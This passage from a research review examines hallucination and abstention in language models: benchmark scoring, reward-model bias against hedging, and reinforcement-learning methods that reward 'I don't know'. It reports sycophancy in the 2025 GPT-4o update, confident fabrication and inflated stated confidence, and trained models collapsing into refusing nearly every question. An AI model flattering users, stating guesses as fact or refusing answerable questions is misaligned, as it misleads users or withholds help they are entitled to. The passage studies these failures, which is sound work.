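The two models' scores are almost equal at a penalty of 0.5 and almost 150 points apart at a penalty of 9. A bank or hospital that chose between them on accuracy would pick Fable 5.1, which scores worse at a penalty of 9 than a model that never answers.

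Changing the penalty can also separate models with equal published scores. If two models both score 50 and one has an accuracy 10 points higher, its share of wrong answers must also be 10 points higher. At a penalty of 9, it would finish 80 points behind the other model. A score at one penalty therefore isn't enough to choose a model for high-stakes work, but readers can use the score and the accuracy to recalculate the score for any penalty.

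Fable 5.1 might abstain more if the prompt announced a penalty of 9 for wrong answers, as the models that Kalai and colleagues tested did. Carbon's score stays above zero here without that warning.

Its results do show that a frontier model can combine a low hallucination rate with high accuracy. That was less clear in April, when Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate but got at most about a third of the questions right. But few people could use Carbon when the results came out, because Google was offering it first to organizations that defend against cyberattacks.

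### Models that decline too much

A model can easily get a low hallucination rate by answering almost nothing, and one that always abstained would have a rate of 0%. The lowest rate on the September leaderboard, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, which is tiny by current standards, with roughly a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training).

The index limits this by giving abstentions 0 points, but it doesn't measure over-abstention, because the score is the same whether or not the model would have answered correctly. Carbon declined or only partly answered about 37% of the questions, against 10% for Fable 5.1. Some of the 9-point gap in accuracy between them may therefore come from questions that Carbon declined but could have answered correctly. Testing this would require a second run in which Carbon had to answer every question, like the one in which Kalai and colleagues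 instructed GPT-5-mini to guess. Carbon was declining too often for a penalty of 1 if it got more than half of the extra answers right, or for a penalty of 9 if it got more than 90% of them right.

AA-Omniscience now makes up 15% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into one score. Accuracy accounts for 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate accounts for 5%. Developers who want to rank higher on the index therefore have a reason to reduce guessing.

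But the formula can lower a model's score when it gets one more question right. Suppose Fable 5.1 took 100 questions, got 68 right and 22 wrong, and declined 10. If it then answered one of those 10 correctly, the extra accuracy would add 0.10 points to its Intelligence Index. But its 22 errors would now be divided by the 31 questions it didn't get right, instead of 32, so its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 71%, which would subtract 0.11 points. Its score would fall very slightly even though the model had become more useful and no less honest. Using the Net Score itself would avoid this, because an additional right answer always raises it.

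### Differences between subjects

No model led in every subject when AA-Omniscience launched. Claude 4.1 Opus came first in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast, a lighter model, ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science. A law firm and a hospital could reasonably have chosen different models, and neither could have relied on the overall ranking.

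Ranking first in health does not mean a model gives good medical advice. One question asks how many arteries cross the pelvic brim to enter the lesser pelvis in adult males. A model could know that and still miss a symptom, or give sound advice without knowing it. The law questions likewise test whether a model can name a case or provision, not whether it can apply one to a client's situation.

The test also excludes search, which most assistants now have. A model that guesses from memory might look the fact up if it could, so its hallucination rate may overstate the risk to users. But a model might also fail to realize that it needs to search, so Jackson and colleagues suggest that cautious models with little knowledge, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, could be well suited to work with search tools. They didn't test this. One-line answers also don't show how often a model includes false details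 in long answers. HalluHard, a benchmark of longer conversations, comes closer to measuring that. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from the US and UK.

### Questions without an answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience is supposed to have exactly one right answer, so the agent that wrote them threw out questions that were too ambiguous, even though users ask such questions. For example, it rejected one about how much copper the Bingham Canyon mine would produce at a price of 70 cents per pound.

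AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, uses 20 datasets to test whether models abstain on questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises, outdated information or no objective answer. For some of the datasets, the researchers removed information needed to solve ordinary maths and science problems. A language model judges whether each response abstains.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on AbstentionBench and found that larger models did little better than smaller ones. Models trained to reason step by step abstained 24% less on average than comparable models without that training, even in maths and science, the focus of such training. A plausible reason is that the training problems nearly always have a solution. Carefully written instructions increased abstention but did not fix the problem.

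The 24% figure applies to an early generation of reasoning models. Later results on AA-Omniscience suggest that reasoning need not make a model guess more on factual questions, since the Grok 4.20 model with the lowest hallucination rate in April 2026 was a reasoning model. But a model can be good at abstaining when it lacks a fact and still fail to detect that a question leaves out necessary information. Carbon's 11% is not evidence that it would detect the omission when a dog's owner asks for a prednisone dose without giving the dog's weight.

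## The GPT-4o update of 2025 and preference training that penalises hedging

On 28 April 2025 OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, three days after releasing it. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and urged them towards impulsive decisions. Developers can train a model directly on people's ratings, as OpenAI did for this update, whereas benchmark scores influence abstention indirectly, through developers' choices about which models to build and release.

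### What OpenAI added and what testing missed

OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training in more detail. After pretraining, the model learns to imitate good responses and then goes through reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals rate each response it writes. Some signals measure whether a response is correct or safe, and others whether users like it.

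The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes to the model, weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company called this an early assessment and did not give the weight of any signal.

A new signal can do this even if the old one stays the same. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank reply 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs count for 20% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, by 0.60 to 0.50. If they count for 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.65 to 0.60.

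OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, but none of its pre-release tests tracked flattery. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the flattery because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had been used in training.

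OpenAI also said that it had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to block a release. It promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to hold a model back in future.

The incident shows that rewarding users' approval can noticeably change a model's behaviour, and that tests based on approval can miss the change. It is not direct evidence about guessing, because neither account reports whether the updated model invented more facts or abstained less often.

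Wrong guesses could go unnoticed in the same way, because people who ask a question usually don't know the answer. Suppose 20% of a model's guesses are right, and users notice only one in ten of the wrong ones. They will then approve of 92% of the guesses, including the 72% that are wrong but unnoticed. Users will always notice an "I don't know", so their ratings will favour guessing unless they approve of that answer more than 92% of the time.

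### How training turns ratings into phrasing

A thumbs rating applies to a single response, but preference training usually relies on comparisons between responses. For example, a rater might be asked to choose between two replies to a question about the capital of Palau, "It's Ngerulmud" and "I'm not sure, maybe it's Ngerulmud". The dataset records which reply the rater picked but not why.

The reward model then learns to give each response a score. In the usual method, if two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a rater will choose the first is

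1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

When two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 point raises that chance to about 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices. Any feature that chosen responses tend to share, including their phrasing, can improve the fit.

The assistant's training then favours responses with high scores. If a hedge lowers the score by about the same amount whether the answer is right or wrong, the assistant will score higher by dropping all hedges. Training could preserve hedges on doubtful answers alone only if the reward model could identify which answers are doubtful, and it may be no more accurate about Palau than the assistant is.

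Some developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The assistant can still pick up a bias against hedging, because the comparisons are the same.

### How reward models score hedges and confidence

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, provided early evidence that reward models penalise hedges. They tested a reward model published by OpenAssistant, an open-source project, on questions about capital cities, with replies in 30 common phrasings. Plain statements averaged a score of 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm 100% certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's" averaged −1.86. If the scores follow the formula above, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged replies corresponds to a predicted 99.7% chance that a rater would choose the plain one.

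The ratings behind this reward model show a much weaker tendency. In the four datasets used to train it, Zhou and colleagues found hedges in 4.47% of the responses that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Emphatic language was also slightly more common in rejected responses, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged text 8% less often than emphatic text and 9% less often than plain text. The raters were therefore biased against hedges but did not particularly favour emphasis.

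The reward model seems to have exaggerated a small human bias, although the two measurements aren't fully comparable. One-line replies about a capital city differ almost only in their hedging, whereas the responses in the datasets also differ in many other ways.

One of those differences could be quality. Zhou and colleagues asked nine chat models from 2023 to express their certainty while answering multiple-choice questions. The models' emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and their hedged answers only 32%. A rater who cared only about accuracy would have rejected hedged answers more often than emphatic ones. Hedged responses do lose more often in the datasets, but the datasets don't show how much of this is because raters dislike hedging itself.

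*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem for reward models by comparing two copies of the same response. The responses came from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and each copy had an added line stating the writer's confidence. One copy got a random score from 7 to 10 and the other a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, whether the response was good or bad.

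Leng and colleagues then added low confidence scores to the good responses and high ones to the bad responses. The reward models chose the bad response much more often than they had without the scores.

### What training does to stated confidence

A bias in the reward model matters only if the assistant learns it. Leng and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, and asked them to state their confidence in each answer. The table shows Llama3-8B's results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

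| Training | Right answers | Calibration error (points) | Average stated confidence | Separates right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 71.8% | 20.8 | 92.6% | 0.59 |
| Ordinary preference training | 76.4% | 17.3 | 93.7% | 0.58 |
| Same reward model, with prompts asking for confidence | 77.5% | 22.2 | 99.7% | 0.51 |
| Retrained reward model (PPO-M) | 77.1% | 12.1 | 89.1% | 0.56 |
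| Adjusted reward calculation (PPO-C) | 77.0% | 4.6 | 81.6% | 0.58 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Average confidence is the sum of the two columns before it. This sum is exact if the model was overconfident at every level and slightly too high otherwise. In the last column, 1 means the model was always more confident in its right answers than in its wrong answers, and 0.5 is the value expected by chance.

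The bias was clearest when some training prompts asked for a confidence score and the reward model was left unchanged. Llama3-8B learned to state a confidence close to 100% almost every time. These scores gave practically no indication of which answers were right, so an operator could not have used them to decide when the model should abstain.

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary preference training also worsens calibration, but most of their results for Llama3-8B point the other way. They tested the model on six datasets with two styles of prompt, and its calibration error fell in nine of the twelve cases. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the error fell from 44 points to 26 when the model reasoned step by step, because accuracy rose from 55% to 74% while stated confidence, calculated as in the table, rose only from 98.5% to 99.6%. Stated confidence rose at least slightly in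 all twelve cases, but accuracy usually rose by more.

When Mistral-7B answered directly, its error increased on five of the six datasets, though by less than 2 points each time.

Other comparisons also find that models are more confident after preference training. Zhou and colleagues found that earlier GPT and LLaMA-2 models hedged more often than they used emphasis before preference training, and did the reverse afterwards. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B: one that was only pretrained, one that was then trained to imitate example responses, and one that was trained further with DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Moon's 2026 measurements on small open models, described in the first section, show a change in the same direction.

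*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* attributes the difference to the loss used at each stage. Pretraining and imitation use a "proper" loss, which is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. DPO does not, so a model can lower its loss by becoming overconfident.

Most of these models are small, and several are old. Repeating the comparison on a current frontier model would require copies from before and after preference training, which developers rarely release.

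### Two ways to repair the reward

Leng and colleagues tried two fixes, both of which reward confidence only when it accompanies a good response. One of them, PPO-M, changes the reward model used with PPO, their reinforcement learning algorithm. They made four versions of each pair of responses in the training data by adding high and low confidence scores to both the chosen response and the rejected one. They then trained the reward model to score chosen responses higher when the stated confidence was high, and rejected responses higher when it was low. This requires no new human ratings.

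PPO-C keeps the old reward model and changes how training uses its scores. It first removes the stated confidence from a response and scores what is left. If that score is r, the running average of recent scores is m, and the stated confidence is s on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5).

Suppose the average is 1 and a response scores 3. Stating 90% confidence raises its reward to 4.6, while stating 10% lowers it to 1.4. For a response that scores −1, stating 90% lowers the reward to −2.6 and stating 10% raises it to 0.6.

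Both repairs reduced calibration error with little effect on accuracy, and the models scored about as well on two tests of general chat ability as models trained the ordinary way. But the repairs are less useful for deciding when to abstain. On CommonsenseQA, PPO-C cut calibration error from 17.3 points to 4.6, mainly because the model learned to state lower confidence overall. It got no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. On the other datasets, this ability improved in some cases and got worse in others.

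The PPO-C formula also doesn't reward a model for stating 70% confidence when that is accurate. The reward is linear in the stated confidence, s, so the expected reward is highest at full confidence when the expected score is above average, and at zero confidence when it is below average.

Both methods define a good response by human preferences or by the reward model's score. If raters like a convincing falsehood, PPO-M will train the reward model to score it higher when it is stated confidently. Avoiding this would require checking answers against the facts.

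Zhou and colleagues suggest working on the ratings instead, for example by training raters to notice their bias against uncertainty or adding more hedged responses to the data. They also consider swapping the labels on some comparisons, but warn that this could introduce new biases.

### Whether the model has a usable sign that it is guessing

A model can hedge the right answers only if something inside it differs between knowing and guessing. A calibration chart that OpenAI published in 2023 suggests that such a difference exists in GPT-4. On questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, OpenAI compared the probability that the model assigned to each option with how often that option was correct. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points before post-training (all training that follows pretraining) and 7.4 points afterwards.

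The pretrained model therefore had a very good estimate of its chance of being right, at least on these questions. The chart doesn't show that later training destroyed this information. If a model's "90%" answers are right 80% of the time, an operator can relabel them as 80%. But if the model reports nearly the same confidence for every answer, as Llama3-8B did when the reward model favoured high confidence, relabelling can't show which answers are more likely to be right.

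Multiple choice also makes estimation easier, because the possible answers are already listed. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* extends the result to answers in the model's own words by grouping those with the same meaning. Pretrained models, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated on this measure when they answered without step-by-step reasoning.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one possible source of abstention in a finished assistant. The researchers looked in Claude 3.5 Haiku for "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, and found a group that leads the model to reply that it doesn't have enough information. These features are active by default when a user asks a question. If the question mentions something familiar, other features suppress them and the model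 answers.

When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name suppressed the model's default refusal, and the model answered "Basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it declined to answer. They then switched on the "known answer" features, and the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

The suppression depends on whether a name is familiar, and a model can recognise a name without knowing the answer. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined the same question about a less famous researcher without any intervention.

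This could explain some hallucinations about well-known people and subjects, but the evidence comes from a handful of prompts to one model. Anthropic notes that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. Some interventions also failed. For example, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan.

The default also shows that post-training can increase abstention as well as reduce it, depending on what the developer rewards. When the researchers gave the same model a sentence about Batkin to complete, without the chat format, it made up a sport. It declined in the chat format because Anthropic had trained it to avoid such guesses as an assistant.

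### How people respond to hedged and plain answers

Zhou and colleagues also tested how phrasing affects people's decisions. They showed 25 participants in the US difficult questions about capital cities, along with the first words of an AI agent's reply. Participants had to choose between relying on the answer and looking it up. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the reply was emphatic or a plain statement, and looked it up about 90% of the time when the reply was hedged. People can therefore treat a model's guess as certain even when it isn't worded emphatically.

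Good calibration inside a model may not protect its users if its wording doesn't show how confident it is. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, describes a model that is 70% confident in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but if it begins every reply with "The answer is", a user can't tell that 15 are wrong. DeVilling proposes that assistants state answers plainly above 90% confidence, qualify them at medium confidence, and begin with the uncertainty below 60%.

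In a second set of experiments, each group had 25 new participants, who played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had made the right decision. Scoring followed the rule from the first section, with an error penalty of 1, and looking up the answer counted as an abstention.

One group got an agent that was emphatic only when it was right and hedged only when it was wrong, and made the correct decision 97% of the time. The second group's agent gave five wrong answers emphatically during the first 20 rounds. That group made the correct decision 76% of the time in the rounds with miscalibrated answers and only 86% afterwards, even though the agent's phrasing had become reliable. They also became slightly more likely to rely on hedged answers, all of which were wrong.

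For the third group, the agent hedged five correct answers in the early rounds. Performance initially fell further, to 66%, but recovered to 98%. Too much hedging did more harm in the short run, but confident errors had a longer-lasting effect.

The experiments support hedging only when hedged answers are more likely to be wrong. They were also small and artificial. Zhou and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove careless ones, and participants could look up an answer without penalty. People in a hurry might rely on hedged answers more often than the participants did, and people asking about a medicine might rely on unhedged answers less often.

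### Whether companies gain from abstention

Measurements support the claims that raters choose hedged responses less often and that training on reward models can raise a model's stated confidence. There is much less evidence for the stronger claim that companies knowingly tune assistants for engagement at the expense of abstention.

DeVilling argues that confident fabrication is a structural result of preference training, because the reward depends on satisfying users and not on the truth. He cites a commercial model that gave the exact time in Tokyo, then replied when questioned that it had no access to a clock. The paper offers no new measurements, and its claim that truth plays no part in the reward is too strong. OpenAI lists correctness among the considerations for its reward signals. GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, also improved considerably after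 post-training, although OpenAI had not checked whether the test questions appeared in its post-training data.

The GPT-4o incident gives the stronger claim some support. OpenAI's A/B tests measured usage as well as ratings, and the company put users' positive reactions ahead of its testers' doubts. But neither of OpenAI's accounts of the incident suggests that it discouraged abstention to keep people using ChatGPT. In the first account, it promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

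A company whose chatbot abstains more than its rivals' chatbots could plausibly lose customers, even if it gives them better information. Someone who keeps getting "I don't know" can switch to a chatbot that answers, and may never discover that some of its answers are false.

The size of this effect depends on how often an honest assistant would abstain in ordinary use, and benchmark figures are a poor guide to that. GPT-5-mini declined more than half of the questions in SimpleQA, but those are hard factual questions. Many everyday requests, such as rewriting an email, give a model little reason to abstain. A developer also has to weigh the customers it loses to abstention against those who leave after discovering an error.

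Developers now also have some commercial reasons to reduce guessing. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though the older o4-mini was more accurate on SimpleQA, and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index scores models higher for a low hallucination rate. Both facts are evidence against the idea that the market rewards only models that always answer, though neither proves that customers will pay for abstention.

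An AI supplier's incentive to make its model abstain probably varies with the customer. A hospital that audits a sample of answers will find errors that users don't report with a thumbs-down button, so its supplier has more to gain from abstention than a company whose users rarely check the answers.

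## TruthRL and its successors: rewarding abstention during training

Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers usually gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this binary reward to train two small open models on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions, a collection of questions people typed into Google. After training, the abstention rate on the test questions fell from 6.0% to zero for Llama-3.1-8B and from 32.5% to zero for Qwen2.5-7B.

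Both models also learned to answer more questions correctly. Llama's right answers rose from 38.7% to 56.3%, and its wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7%. Qwen's right answers rose by 14 percentage points, but its wrong answers rose by 18.5 points because it now guessed at questions it used to decline.

### A reward with three values

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a method first published in September 2025, awards 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The AA-Omniscience test uses the same scoring.

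Both papers train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same question, and a second model marks each one against a reference answer. Each response then gets an "advantage", which is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely.

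Suppose the model writes eight responses to a question, four wrong answers and four abstentions. Under the binary reward, all eight earn the same, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Under the three-valued reward, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Each wrong answer therefore has an advantage of −1 and each abstention +1, so the model becomes more likely to abstain. Groups with a different mix of responses give different results.

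| Group of eight responses | Advantage of a right answer | Of an abstention | Of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 wrong, 4 abstentions | – | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 right, 4 wrong, 3 abstentions | +1.98 | +0.54 | −0.90 |
| 5 right, 1 wrong, 2 abstentions | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

Abstentions have a positive advantage whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, and a negative advantage when it contains fewer.

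Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The table shows Llama's results on CRAG when it could also read retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |

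The three-valued reward more than halved the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by about 4 points compared with the binary reward. The improvement carried over to three sets of questions that the model had not trained on. On HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, wrong answers fell from 49.0% to 14.9% and right answers rose from 44.6% to 52.3%.

The model also abstained when it should have. On a subset of CRAG so hard that almost no method answered any question correctly, it declined to answer 84.5% of the questions, while the model trained with the binary reward answered nearly all of them wrongly. There was some over-abstention, though. In the setting without retrieved documents, Qwen's share of correct answers on CRAG fell from 30.6% to 24.9%.

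An older approach, R-Tuning, teaches abstention by imitation. Developers find the questions a model keeps getting wrong, replace the reference answers with "I don't know", and train the model to copy the new answers. When Wei and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% of them, although the original model could solve 83%. The TruthRL model abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%. The TruthRL model seems to have learned something about how likely it is to answer correctly, whereas the R-Tuning model had mostly learned to write "I don't know".

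### The threshold this reward teaches

With an error penalty of 1, answering earns a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold is far too low for a question about a prednisone dose. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the threshold also stays fixed, however hard the training questions are.

A developer can move the threshold by changing the reward for abstaining. If that reward is *a*, the threshold is (1 + *a*)/2. A reward of 0.8 gives a threshold of 90%, the same as an error penalty of 9. A reward of −0.5 gives a threshold of 25%.

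In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied this reward for the models Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B. They used MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" to the four options. The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
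|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

When the reward for abstaining is −0.5, the threshold equals the 25% chance of guessing correctly among four options, so abstaining is never better than guessing. Both models stopped abstaining at this setting. They abstained more as the reward rose, but Granite's abstention rate increased far too abruptly, and it ended up declining every question.

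Qwen responded more sensibly, but whether the training helped depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, the untrained Qwen and the version trained with a reward of 0.3 both score 38 points per hundred questions. With a penalty of 3, the untrained version scores −17 and the trained version scores +17. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

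Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 and found that 0 worked best. But they scored the models with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, which favours a reward of 0 because both set the threshold for answering at 50% confidence. With a penalty of 3, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores 3.1 points per hundred questions, and the one trained with a reward of 0 scores −1.6, slightly worse than never answering.

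A reward for abstaining has no effect if the model never abstains during training, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses the model produces. When Jha and colleagues gave Granite open-ended maths problems, it abstained on 0.03% of them before training and on none after training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining. They got it to abstain by first training it to imitate solutions, a random 30% of which they had replaced with "I don't know".

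### Why models stop answering

The main failure of this kind of training is that the model abstains on every question, as Granite did. Llama soon did the same when Gao and colleagues trained it on Natural Questions with TruthRL's reward and a small batch size of 64.

Gao and colleagues trace the problem to the mix of response groups early in training. Among groups that contain any abstentions, the most common are those where every other response is wrong, and each of these groups pushes the model towards abstaining. Once all the responses in a group are abstentions, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and learning stops. The researchers call this the "abstention trap".

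Models rewarded for abstaining can abstain far more often than would maximize their reward. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained search agents that look for evidence on Wikipedia over several steps before answering. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0. When abstaining also earned 0, the agent got 49.3% of questions right. When abstaining earned 0.05 points, the agent should have declined only questions it had less than a 5% chance of getting right, but it declined 99.9% of all questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models drift towards refusing because it is much easier than a long search.

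Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that this collapse can happen when three conditions all hold: answering every question would lose points on average, abstaining is a separate action that the model chooses, and the decision whether to answer relies on parameters shared by all questions. Training on hard questions then reduces the model's overall tendency to answer, so it stops answering easy ones too.

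The model has trouble recovering because the learning signal is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is its probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when s is 50%, but only about 0.0001 when s is 0.01%. Developers normally add a "KL penalty" to keep a model close to its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues show that the penalty's pull contains the same factor, so it fades at the same time.

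Their experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, short trivia questions and a training mix designed to meet the first condition. They tracked 500 questions that the model was good at. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1%. When the researchers forced it to answer, it still got 94–97% right, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 100%. A 7-billion-parameter model's probability of answering also collapsed within ten steps, and it took more than 6,000 steps to begin answering most of these questions again.

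A developer could easily miss the collapse. If answering loses points on average, the model's average reward rises towards zero as it answers less often, so the training curve appears to show progress.

The first condition may explain why TruthRL worked for Wei and colleagues. The table lists three papers' runs with the +1, 0, −1 reward.

| Run | Right minus wrong before training (points) | Abstained after training |
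|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues, Qwen-3-4B | +38.1 | 16% |
| Wei and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B with documents | +10.6 | 32% |
| Wei and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B with documents | +5.3 | 24% |
| Jha and colleagues, Granite-3.3-2B | −3.8 | 78% |
| Wei and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B without documents | −4.4 | 45% |
| Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | −16.6 | 54% |
| Wei and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B without documents | −17.4 | 66% |
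| Gao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | −21.5 | 83% |

After training, models that started with a positive score abstained on at most a third of the questions, while those that started with a negative score abstained on almost half or more. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, since a model that knows less ought to abstain more anyway.

### Adjusting the reward to the question

Several fixes still let the model choose whether to abstain, but vary the reward for abstaining from question to question. Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, sets this reward using the group of responses sampled for each question. If any response in the group is right, abstaining loses a point, the same as a wrong answer. If none is right, abstaining gains a point. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use the binary reward, which does not encourage abstention and lets the model improve its answers.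 In the second, all questions use the group-based reward.

Both parts of the first stage matter. When Gao and colleagues used only the binary reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again. Without the binary reward, Llama answered 36.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 42.7% with the full method.

KARL avoided the trap, but its model made more mistakes than the one trained with TruthRL's reward. The table shows Natural Questions results per hundred questions.

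| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, three-valued reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 26.0 | −7.4 |
| Qwen, three-valued reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 6.8 | −3.4 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 2.1 | −46.3 |

Gao and colleagues rank KARL first for both models, using a "reliability" score that doesn't include an error penalty. By the penalized scores, KARL is better only for Llama and only when the stakes are low. KARL's training rule helps explain this. If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, it has a 57% chance of getting at least one of eight attempts right, in which case training penalizes it for abstaining. That makes sense if the aim is to bring out everything the model might know, but not if the user needs to rely on a single answer.

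Zhang and colleagues' method, AWA-RL, estimates the model's chance of success, p, on each question before training. The reward for abstaining is 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. This reward also drops when the model abstains more often across a batch than the estimates predict, which counteracts a collapse into excessive abstention.

With γ at 0.2, AWA-RL trained an agent from scratch without collapse; the agent got 45.9% of questions right and declined 24.6%. For an agent that had first imitated 5,000 searches by a stronger model, the share of its answers that were right rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions it got right fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. But the imitation alone was enough to prevent collapse. After it, training with a fixed abstention reward of 0.6 produced an agent that was right in 75.0% of its answers and on 43.8% of all questions.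 AWA-RL with γ at 1 produced similar results, 73.8% and 45.8%.

AWA-RL's preferred setting also trains the model to use a low threshold for answering. If the estimates are accurate and the batch adjustment is zero, answering beats abstaining when p is greater than 1 − p^γ. This threshold is about 25% at γ = 0.2 and still only 50% at γ = 1.

Pan and colleagues' method, TIAR, keeps TruthRL's reward but changes the advantage of abstentions. It adds 1 − 2q to each abstention's advantage, where q is the share of attempted answers that are right. In the group with four wrong answers and four abstentions, q is zero, so an abstention's advantage rises from 1 to 2. Pan and colleagues add this term after the usual advantage calculation because changing the reward itself alters the group's average, which weakens the signal from rare right answers. In their test, changing the reward instead lowered average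 accuracy by 0.76 points.

The correction is zero when q is 50%, so TIAR strengthens the incentive without changing the threshold. Its measured benefit is small. With Llama-3.1-8B, it beat TruthRL on 17 of 31 AbstentionBench datasets, on a measure combining how many unanswerable questions the model declines with how often its abstentions are justified. Average accuracy was nearly the same (72.6% against 72.7%). Each result comes from a single training run, so its lead on 17 datasets could easily be due to chance.

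The more recent *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also makes the reward depend on the model's confidence. It penalises wrong answers more when the model gave the words of its answer a high average probability. It then accounts for how much evidence each group of attempts provides. Four wrong answers in four attempts raise the reward for abstaining to 0.47, but one wrong answer in one attempt raises it only to 0.25.

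On three question sets, CalibraRL averaged 14.2% wrong answers with Llama3-8B, compared with 20.3% for TruthRL, and 19.2% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 22.9%. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, however, the two methods score the same for Llama, because CalibraRL also gave fewer right answers. Raising CalibraRL's adjustable threshold from 25% to 75% had only modest and uneven effects.
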